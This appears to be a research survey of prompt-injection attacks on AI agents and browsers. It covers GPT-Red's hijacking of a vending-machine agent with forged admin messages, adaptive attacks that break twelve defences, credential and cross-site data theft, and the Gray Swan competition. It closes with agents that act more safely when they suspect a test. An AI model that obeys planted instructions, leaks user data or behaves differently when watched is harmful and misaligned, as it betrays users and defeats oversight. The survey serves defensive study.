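OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a system it hadn't built, a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. An AI agent named Vendy runs the machine. It talks to customers in Slack, tracks the stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulated copy, where it could send messages and see which tools the agent used.

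GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in the simulation, it achieved all three against the live agent. Its attack used forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

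The case shows that an attacker can develop an attack in a simulation and use it successfully on a working business. But it involved one agent, and the simulation closely resembled the live system. OpenAI did not report how many attacks worked in simulation but failed on the live system, so the transfer rate is unknown. Vendy read text messages and called tools, but did not operate a screen. The attacker wrote to Vendy as a customer would, so the attack is closer to direct injection than to an instruction planted in a web page.

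### GPT-6 Astra and attacks from outside

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23%, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI dropped two older sets of injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

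The card also includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

The two tests can be compared roughly by converting the GPT-Red rates to 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

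1 − 0.9623¹⁵ ≈ 44% for Sol, and 1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3% for Astra.

Sol did better against Gray Swan's attacks than this calculation predicts, and Astra did worse. The improvement from Sol to Astra was also much smaller on Gray Swan's test, about threefold. One possible reason is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, since OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods both to train and to test it. The two tests also used different tasks, which could explain some or all of the difference. OpenAI says the Astra version in Gray Swan's test had safeguards enabled but doesn't say this about Sol, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

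The published result combines coding, tools and computer use, so it doesn't give a separate rate for computer use. Two other tests in the card are closer to simulated applications. In one, OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI classifies this test as communication between agents, but instructions that a third party leaves on a message board are also prompt injections. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't represent ordinary browsing.

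The second test placed agents in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales software. The risks came from ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Without instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. These tests mainly measure honest mistakes, but they show that a screen-based agent can cause similar harm without an attacker.

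Other models in the same family may be less resistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's October tests. If the attacks were the same as in Astra's test, they succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol. The September figures also don't apply to GPT-6 Astra's successor, which OpenAI covers in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

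### Anthropic's results for screens and browsers

Anthropic trains its models against injections and also uses safeguards outside the model. In one of its system cards, it reports injection results separately for coding, computer use and browser use, and describes external testing and a live programme that pays people to find attacks.

For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), averaging the results from coding and graphical interfaces would have hidden most of the risk to computer-use agents. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

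If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard. About a fifth withstood every attempt. The average rate may therefore matter less to a user than whether their particular task is vulnerable.

For its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic built an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The published chart shows results for each model without safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones. Comparing the models without safeguards helps show how much of an improvement comes from the model itself, although a new model differs from its predecessor in more than its injection training. The attacker is internal, so outsiders can't run it against other companies' agents.

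Later models did much better. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) had an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on its system card. With that many scenarios, the result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. It applies to Anthropic's own software, so a developer who uses the model with different browser tools may not get the same protection.

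On a Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI reported a higher rate, 8.5%, for GPT-6 Astra, but the companies may have used different attacks, settings or safeguards, so the figures don't establish a ranking. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to a separate system card for its safety results.

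### Google's layers of protection

Google DeepMind (2025) described a layered defence that trains the model to resist injections, checks its inputs and outputs with classifiers, and limits what the surrounding system allows. It also recommended testing with adaptive attacks. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* reports that Google trained protections into this browser-operating model against misuse, unexpected behaviour and injections. Developers can also stop the model from automatically completing potentially harmful actions.

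In 2026, Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash and described "targeted adversarial training" against injections. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google published no research or attack-testing results to support this. Without a description of the attacker or the training pages, outsiders can't tell whether the method resembles ARLAS, GPT-Red or training on a fixed set of examples.

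Google also offers a scanner that looks for hidden hostile instructions in screenshots. The scanner is optional, according to Google's developer guide, *Computer use*. Two products built on the same Gemini model can therefore have different protection, depending on whether their developers turn it on.

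## Does trained resistance survive new attacks without blocking legitimate work?

Agents trained against one attacker often do worse against another. AdvSim2Real's agent completed about half as many tasks under attacks from Kimi-K3 as under attacks from those it trained against. Some of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI held back from GPT-5.6's training still worked nearly half the time. An agent can become hard to hijack by treating everything on the screen as untrusted, but then it fails at tasks that depend on on-screen instructions.

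### Why the order of moves matters

Researchers usually test a proposed defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this favours the defender, because a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. Researchers studying image classifiers were slow to learn this, and variants of simple attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language model researchers are repeating the mistake.

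Write s(a, D) for the success rate of attack a against defence D. A fixed test covers only the attacks on a published list L. A real attacker can choose from a much larger set A, which includes L, so

max s(a, D) over A ≥ max s(a, D) over L.

The developer of D has usually seen L and may have tuned D to it, which widens the gap. A successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but nobody can search all of A to prove that it is strong.

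Nasr and colleagues built attackers that each propose an attack, run it against the defended system, score the response and use the score to improve the next attempt. Some use a language model to search for better wordings, some use reinforcement learning, and one uses the target model's gradients. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents by hand.

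### What happened to twelve defences

The study covers twelve defences. Some add reminders to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two target users who ask for harmful content. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

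The table shows results from AgentDojo, where agents call functions and have no screen. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) in every row but the last. The search attack could try up to 800 injections per case, and a case counts as a successful attack if any of them worked.

| Defence | Clean completion | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
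| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor, a filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI, a filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, a hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist | 73% | 5% | 96% |

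Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. StruQ, the other model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Both teams of developers had trained their models on attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image classifiers, robustness lasted only when the training attacks were optimised against the model as it learned, and it extended only to the kinds of attack used. ARLAS, DMAST and OpenAI's work with GPT-Red all use roughly this method. Nasr and colleagues tested none of them, so their results are strong evidence against training on fixed attacks but do not settle whether adversarial training works.

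A fixed test can understate how vulnerable a model is. Against GPT-5 Mini (2025) with no added defence, AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate, while the search attack had a 75% success rate.

The search attacker had hundreds of tries and could see how the defended system responded, unlike someone who posts a single product review. But an attacker can often practise privately on the same agent, and successful searches usually took few tries. Against Gemini, the median was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard.

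At least one human contestant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares many people with a single search, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. A defence that doesn't stop attacks can still force attackers to make more attempts. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked without the MELON defence and 0.4% worked with it. MELON made no such difference for GPT-5 in the same scenario, where the rates were already low.

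### Attackers that practise in simulated applications

Simulated applications are well suited to finding new attacks because an automated attacker needs to rerun the same task many times from the same starting point. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) used The Zoo, a set of working web applications on one simulated network that can be reset exactly. MUZZLE first monitors the agent during a harmless task to identify which parts of each page the agent reads. It then selects places within those parts where an ordinary user could write, plants an instruction, and revises its approach if the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's goal.

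Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks in 100 runs across four applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. They count each successful run as a separate attack, though many runs pursued the same goals. Hijacked agents deleted repositories and accounts, gave a user's password to a fake login page, and removed competitors' listings. In three runs, an attack that began in one application caused damage in another. In two of these, an agent that was supposed to inquire about a classified ad deleted a table from a separate business database. A benchmark can't detect this kind of harm if its sites are isolated from each other.

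On three goals, MUZZLE's injections succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 20% for a fixed template from *WASP*. This comparison favours MUZZLE, because the researchers chose goals that it had already achieved. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025 and had no dedicated defences. The study therefore shows how much a fixed test can miss, but not whether trained resistance holds against new attacks.

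*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Its attacker adapts over several steps and tries to make the harmful action look like part of the user's task. The attacker had three attempts at each of 24 forum cases from Liao and colleagues' sandbox, where the agent works through a screen. It succeeded in 16 cases (66.67%) against Qwen3.5-Plus and in 4 (16.67%) against Claude Sonnet 5.5. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for Claude runs from about 7% to 36%. MUZZLE, adapted to the same sandbox, succeeded in 9 cases against Qwen.

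Claude's lower rate may be due as much to an outside safeguard as to its training. Rong and colleagues found that Anthropic's service checked new screenshots for injections and returned a refusal when it found something suspicious. In their tests, the agent completed only 41.67% of the users' tasks overall, and none under two simpler, more explicit attacks.

Rong and colleagues also ran 576 cases with agents that call tools. The attack succeeded within three attempts in 32% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus, 21% against GPT-5.4 and 17% against Claude Haiku 5.5. In some of these cases, the agent recognised the injection and refused, but only after opening private records while investigating it. A test scored only on the agent's final answer would count these as successful refusals.

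When the attacker had to reuse stored strategies, the success rate fell to 3.65% on a task with a changed objective and 2.78% on randomly assigned tasks. The attacker in these tests also couldn't see the agent's reactions, so the drop could come from the unfamiliar tasks, the missing feedback, or both. Either way, an attack that works well in a laboratory may rarely work on a stranger whose task the attacker can't predict.

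### A public competition

Gray Swan, whose attacks OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, also ran a public competition in which people attacked agents, working with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's CAISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

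Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, all models from 2025. Contestants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace against each model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

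Eight of the scenarios involved computer use, on simple web interfaces such as a booking system. Attacks on these succeeded 3.13% of the time, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. The rates varied widely between models. Gemini's rate for computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate for tool use. Opus's rate was also higher for computer use (1.1%) than for tool use (0.6%).

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates are lowered by beginners' attempts and early drafts, which a skilled attacker wouldn't use, and by the requirement that the model also hide the harmful action. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus hid it in only about a quarter of the cases where it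 took the action, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

This low rate is compatible with the 83% that Liao and colleagues found for the same Opus model, since they chose only tasks on which attacks tended to work.

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore make it look almost immune. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

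Robustness was only weakly correlated with general ability. The correlation between a model's success rate under attack and its score on a difficult science test was −0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training method matters more.

A contest quickly becomes outdated, so Gray Swan repeats it with new scenarios and models. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026 and followed them with a public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

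### Checking the action against the user's task

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, start from the failures that Nasr and colleagues found. They argue that most defences examine the wrong thing. A filter checks whether text looks like an injection, but the attacker can keep rewording that text. The attacker can't change the user's request, so their method, RETA, trains the agent to compare its next action with that request.

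Before each action, the agent writes out some reasoning, and a judge rewards it for meeting two conditions:

1. It identifies anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect it.
2. It can justify its next tool calls from the user's task alone, without relying on instructions in the data.

The agent also earns rewards for rejecting the attacker's task and finishing the user's.

RETA's second idea is to diversify the attacks used in training. An attacker that learns only from success tends to find one trick and repeat it. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from such an attacker to the training data. Most of these attacks followed two patterns, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks against the trained agent rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore gives its attacker extra reward for strategies not already covered by a growing catalogue of earlier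 attacks. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-Red and dealt with it by varying the defenders.

In another pilot, the researchers isolated the effect of written reasoning by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate safe responses with and without it.

| Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo | Clean completion | Unfamiliar fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
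| Trained on safe responses | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Trained on safe responses with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

Reasoning stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. With the full method, six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% against one of the two models tested and 3.75% against the other, and no attack reached 10%. He et al. report that the agents kept most of their ability to finish tasks, with or without attacks.

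These results cover two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, that call tools in AgentDojo. They don't cover screenshots, clicks or web pages. All six attacks are automated and have access only to the agent's behaviour. The test also seems small. He and colleagues used 40 cases for adaptive attacks in their opening study, and if they used 40 for each attack here, the two averages would be 7 and 9 successes out of 240. RETA is good evidence that trained agents can resist adaptive attacks, at least in this setting. However, He and colleagues ran the attacks themselves, and Meta SecAlign also looked nearly immune until another group attacked it.

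### Instructions the agent should follow

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on automatic backups by following the software's help page. The agent has to get the steps from the page, which might include opening the settings, choosing a folder and switching on the backup. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds can't do this task. Ordinary software also gives instructions that users don't mention in advance, such as to log in before checking out.

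Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark around such instructions. It pairs 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life with attackers' goals to make 560 cases. In every task, the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction from a third party and change its plan in response to what it finds. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

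According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Holding the agent to its first plan can therefore make it fail at most about 6% of AgentDojo's tasks, but could make it fail all of AgentDyn's. AgentDojo also has few helpful instructions in the content the agent reads, so a defence that ignores all such instructions does little harm there and looks excellent.

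Li and colleagues tested ten defences, many of which had done well on AgentDojo, and found almost all of them either insecure or too restrictive:

- Prompt sandwiching, Spotlighting and the PromptGuard filter let too many attacks through.
- The Protect AI and PIGuard filters couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones, and task completion fell almost to zero.
- Defences that rely on an initial plan lost many tasks because the right steps became clear only along the way.
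- Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, had trouble setting accurate limits when there were many tools.

CaMeL is the clearest example of a defence that depends on an initial plan. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text, so a page can supply values but can't add steps. Nasr and colleagues excluded defences of this kind from their study because the design would have blocked most of the attacks. However, *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, notes that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any model. Its attack success rate was also zero, which would look like perfect performance if reported alone.

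Filters can disrupt legitimate work even where helpful instructions are rare. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding either the Protect AI or the PIGuard filter cut the share of AgentDojo tasks Gemini completed when not under attack from 74% to 39%. Syros and colleagues ran nine detectors on pages recorded during MUZZLE's runs. A Protect AI detector flagged 90% of the pages with injections, but also 98% of the clean ones. The other eight raised few false alarms but caught less than a third of the injections.

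### Why ignoring everything also fails as security

A rule against following instructions on the page can stop only attacks that look like instructions. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly contradict the user. Conartist's attacks mostly give the agent false facts that lead it to infer that a harmful step is necessary. An agent that ignored every command on the page but accepted every statement as true would still be open to these attacks, and it would also fail to follow the legitimate instructions on the help page.

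Whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on where it appears. Li and colleagues note that an instruction in a site's official controls is usually more trustworthy than one in a customer review. A computer-use agent may have an advantage over an agent that calls tools, because a screen's layout shows where text appears, while tools often return text without that context. AgentDyn has no screens, so it can't show whether agents would use this information. An attacker who can add pictures or pop-ups could imitate the official controls.

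RETA's second condition conflicts with the backup task if an agent applies it literally, because the user's request alone doesn't determine the steps on a help page. According to *AutoDojo*, the request leaves open which actions to take in 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, leaves open only details such as a value or a recipient in 30, and specifies everything in 18. An agent trained with RETA might treat "follow the help page" as permission to take the page's steps, or it might refuse them. AgentDojo has too few tasks of this kind to show which it would do.

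Permission to use a page must also have limits. In Liao and colleagues' installation tasks, the harmful commands appear exactly where genuine steps would, in a source the user has approved, so the agent has to consider what each step would do. An agent setting up a backup, for example, may need to choose a folder, but sharing that folder with a stranger wouldn't serve the user's purpose.

A simulated application can test this judgement directly. A researcher could put the same instruction in the help page in one run and in a stranger's comment in another, then check the application's state after each run to see whether the agent obeyed.

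## Do results from simulations predict behaviour in real software?

Researchers use simulation results to support three claims about real products. The first is that a weakness found in a simulation also exists in products, which a single working attack on a product can confirm. The second is that a low attack success rate in a simulation means a low rate in products. Testing this requires measuring several agents in both settings, including some that do well in the simulation. The third is that resistance trained in a simulation carries over to products. To test this, researchers must attack the same agent in a real product before and after training. There is good published evidence that weaknesses carry over, little that low success rates do, and almost none that trained resistance does.

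### Seven browsers and the barrier between websites

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since 1995. It stops a page on one website from reading or changing a page on another, even if one is embedded in the other, as an advertisement often is. A browser agent can bypass this policy because it reads pages from many sites and can type what it has read into any of them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026, using websites they had set up. Four of the agents read embedded content from other sites when asked to summarise a page, and could also fill in forms: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. If an agent with both abilities obeys an instruction planted on one page, it can copy private data from another site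 and send it to the attacker.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this theft on Atlas, using a page to steal data from a site embedded in it and an embedded frame to steal data from the page around it. The other three agents refused a simple request to do what the page instructed. The researchers didn't try more sophisticated injections, so they found only that the same-origin policy won't stop the theft on these three if an injection succeeds. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had less access, which made them safer but less useful.

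According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with them, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI declined, according to the paper, because the researchers lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. That objection is about how easily an attacker could hijack Atlas, not whether a hijacked agent could carry data between sites.

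Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) had already reported data leaks between sites in several agentic browsers. MUZZLE's simulated attacks had a similar effect when an agent reading a classified ad damaged a separate business database.

### Disclosures in June and July 2026

In June, the security company LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking, which gets an agent to act as if it is playing a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. A later step in the game led the agent to the user's work account, where it copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker. The attack worked on all six products tested, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's browser extension, although LayerX used a harmless file in place of real credentials.

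LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic attempted a fix that failed, and three smaller companies didn't reply. According to Android Authority, LayerX reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so the tests don't describe the versions on sale in June. The tests show that the attack can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

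The Hacker News (2026) describes a weakness, reported in July, that didn't depend on the model. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome. Three of these tasks read the user's email, documents or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but the task ran silently if the user had let Claude act without asking.

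Manifold reported the problem on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying flaw, which another company had found in April. Anthropic had responded to the April finding by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. The Hacker News confirmed that the version current in mid-July still had the weakness.

Manifold classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker doesn't plant any text for the agent to read. The prompt comes from Claude's own extension, so a simulated mailbox of hostile messages would not reveal the attack. It works with any Claude model a user can select. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four weaknesses in AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days. Another of the four involved poisoned memory.

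### The same attack on synthetic and real pages

SOPBench, a benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, comes closest to a direct comparison of rates. The user first has the agent handle private information on one page, such as an insurance account. The agent then does a harmless task on another site, such as replying to a comment, and text planted there tells it to reveal the information. The attack counts as successful only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second page. The researchers saw no such leaks when they removed the planted text.

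GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages. The researchers also saved copies of some real pages and ran the same kind of attack on them in BrowserOS, an open-source browser. The table shows how often BrowserOS leaked data with GPT-5.4 as its model.

| Private data from | Leaked to | Synthetic pages | Saved real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | X | 27% | 58% |
| Insurance | X | 46% | 61% |
| Airline | X | 55% | 40% |
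| Insurance | GitHub | 57% | 84% |
| Airline | GitHub | 72% | 63% |
| Any of the three | Google Forms | 100% | 97% to 98% |

The synthetic pages correctly showed that the browser was vulnerable, but some individual rates were far off. The rate at which email data leaked to X more than doubled on the real pages, while the rate for airline data fell by 15 points. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, no rate on X or GitHub changed by more than 7 points. The "real" pages were static copies, so these results don't cover live websites.

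Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial browsers on the synthetic pages. People had to operate these by hand, so each combination of browser and model had only three runs on each of 50 pairs of page types. Atlas, using GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, averaged a little under 60% with GPT-5.4 on the same pairs, so its results were a fair guide to those of the commercial browsers.

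All of these agents did badly on the synthetic pages, so the comparison can't show whether an agent that does well in a simulation is also safe in a product. Anthropic's result of no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios needs checking, but none of these product tests measured the attack success rate against that model. Simulated tests also disagree with one another. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had very different results in Gray Swan's competition and in Liao and colleagues' sandbox. To predict a product's attack success rate, a developer would first have to determine which test resembles the attacks the product will face.

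### How common are injections on the public web?

A simulation measures how often an attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it. The number of successful attacks on real users also depends on how often agents encounter them. If an agent reads N pages, a share e of them contain an injection, and a share s of those injections succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

N × e × s.

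Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often prompt injections appear on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for known patterns and checked the matches, partly by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. At that rate, an agent that read 10,000 randomly chosen pages would have about an 8% chance of encountering at least one.

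Most of these injections had little in common with the attacks in simulated tests. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Others were meant to keep AI systems from copying content, to expose automated visitors, or to promote a product. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 9 of those targeted only the model's system prompt.

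Simulated attackers often write comments or posts, but such user contributions made up only 1.8% of the injections in the main web archive. The sites' own operators wrote about 81%. Most injections were invisible to human readers.

Khodayari and colleagues then had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of the injections. The models followed the injections in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received it as a structured snapshot, which resembles an accessibility tree. The commercial models followed them in 0.6% of runs overall. None of the models could take actions, so these rates don't measure how often an injection would hijack a computer-use agent.

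Google scanned the same public archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. Attempts to steal data were few and crude. But detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

Both scans missed most pages behind a login, including much of social media and all private mailboxes. They could also miss injections with unfamiliar wording and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. The low rate on public pages therefore doesn't apply to email, where an attacker can send an injection directly to a chosen person.

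Some attackers already target agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, has found planted text meant to get advertisements past an AI reviewer.

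The rarity of injections also affects how useful a guard model would be. In Cao and colleagues' tests, WARD raised a false alarm on 0.25% of harmless steps. If each step showed one new page and 8 pages in a million contained an injection, a million pages would produce about 2,500 false alarms and at most 8 correct ones. This problem would not be visible in a test set where half the pages contain attacks.

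### What simulations leave out

Simulated tests are harsher than real use in some ways. In many tests, the attacker knows the user's task, and all of them expose the agent to injections far more often than the public web does. Tests of a model alone also leave out the safeguards a company builds around it. Claude for Chrome, for example, blocks its agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

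Such safeguards can completely change the result even when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues built one called SOPGuard, which labels data with the website it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it into another site. On their benchmark, it cut leaks in BrowserOS from more than half of runs to none and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%. A test of GPT-5.4 without the safeguard would greatly overstate the risk of the protected browser.

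The protection depends on the user reading the question and answering it correctly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss security warnings and grow tired of repeated requests for permission. A simulated user who always stops suspicious actions therefore makes a product look safer than it is, and one who approves everything makes it look more dangerous than it is. In Liao and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's Operator, switching between these two simulated users alone changed the attack success rate about fourfold.

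Other omissions make simulations understate the risk. A real agent often works inside the user's own accounts. All seven browsers in the University of Washington study could show their agents pages as the logged-in user saw them. Atlas, when logged in, and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. A test page with an invented shopper and no payment details gives an attacker much less to exploit.

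Most simulations also erase everything between runs, which makes comparisons fair but removes any danger that builds up over time. Several of the browsers kept a history of earlier conversations and mixed information from different sites. Comet, for example, could list all the animals a test user had claimed to like on pages visited throughout the experiment. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a phishing page, even without containing any instructions, could leave a false bank telephone number in this history, and the agent might later give it to the user without tracking its source.

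Simulations usually lack browser extensions too, so they can't reveal weaknesses like the forged click in Claude for Chrome. Fixed tests also don't include an attacker who studies one valuable victim to learn what that person asks the agent to do, then waits for the right moment to attack.

Even an accurate measurement of a product soon becomes outdated. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a problem a company can solve once, so Google keeps updating its defences.

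### Does trained resistance carry over?

None of the studies covered so far attacked the same agent in a real product before and after simulated training. AdvSim2Real's test in a real browser contained no injections. MirrorGuard learned from text and reduced unsafe actions on real desktop software. This is better evidence, but the researchers prepared the tasks and ran them in virtual machines. In the vending-machine case, the attack carried over from simulation to the live system.

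Atlas provides a partial check. OpenAI says it was training its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red before it released GPT-5.5. Atlas with GPT-5.5 still leaked data in two thirds of the SOPBench runs, under attacks written by people, so the training had not made the browser safe against them. Wang and colleagues could not measure how much the training had helped, because they had no version of GPT-5.5 without it to compare.

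Researchers could run a proper experiment without endangering anyone by installing both versions of an agent in the same browser, giving them test accounts, and planting instructions on websites the researchers own. For a commercial model, only its developer could supply the untrained version. The experiment would also need clean runs and several versions of each page, since Ullrich and colleagues found that changing a colour theme could greatly alter an agent's success at the same task.

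### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects that its actions have no real effects. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which models control simulated robots. Models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and in 6% of hazardous episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

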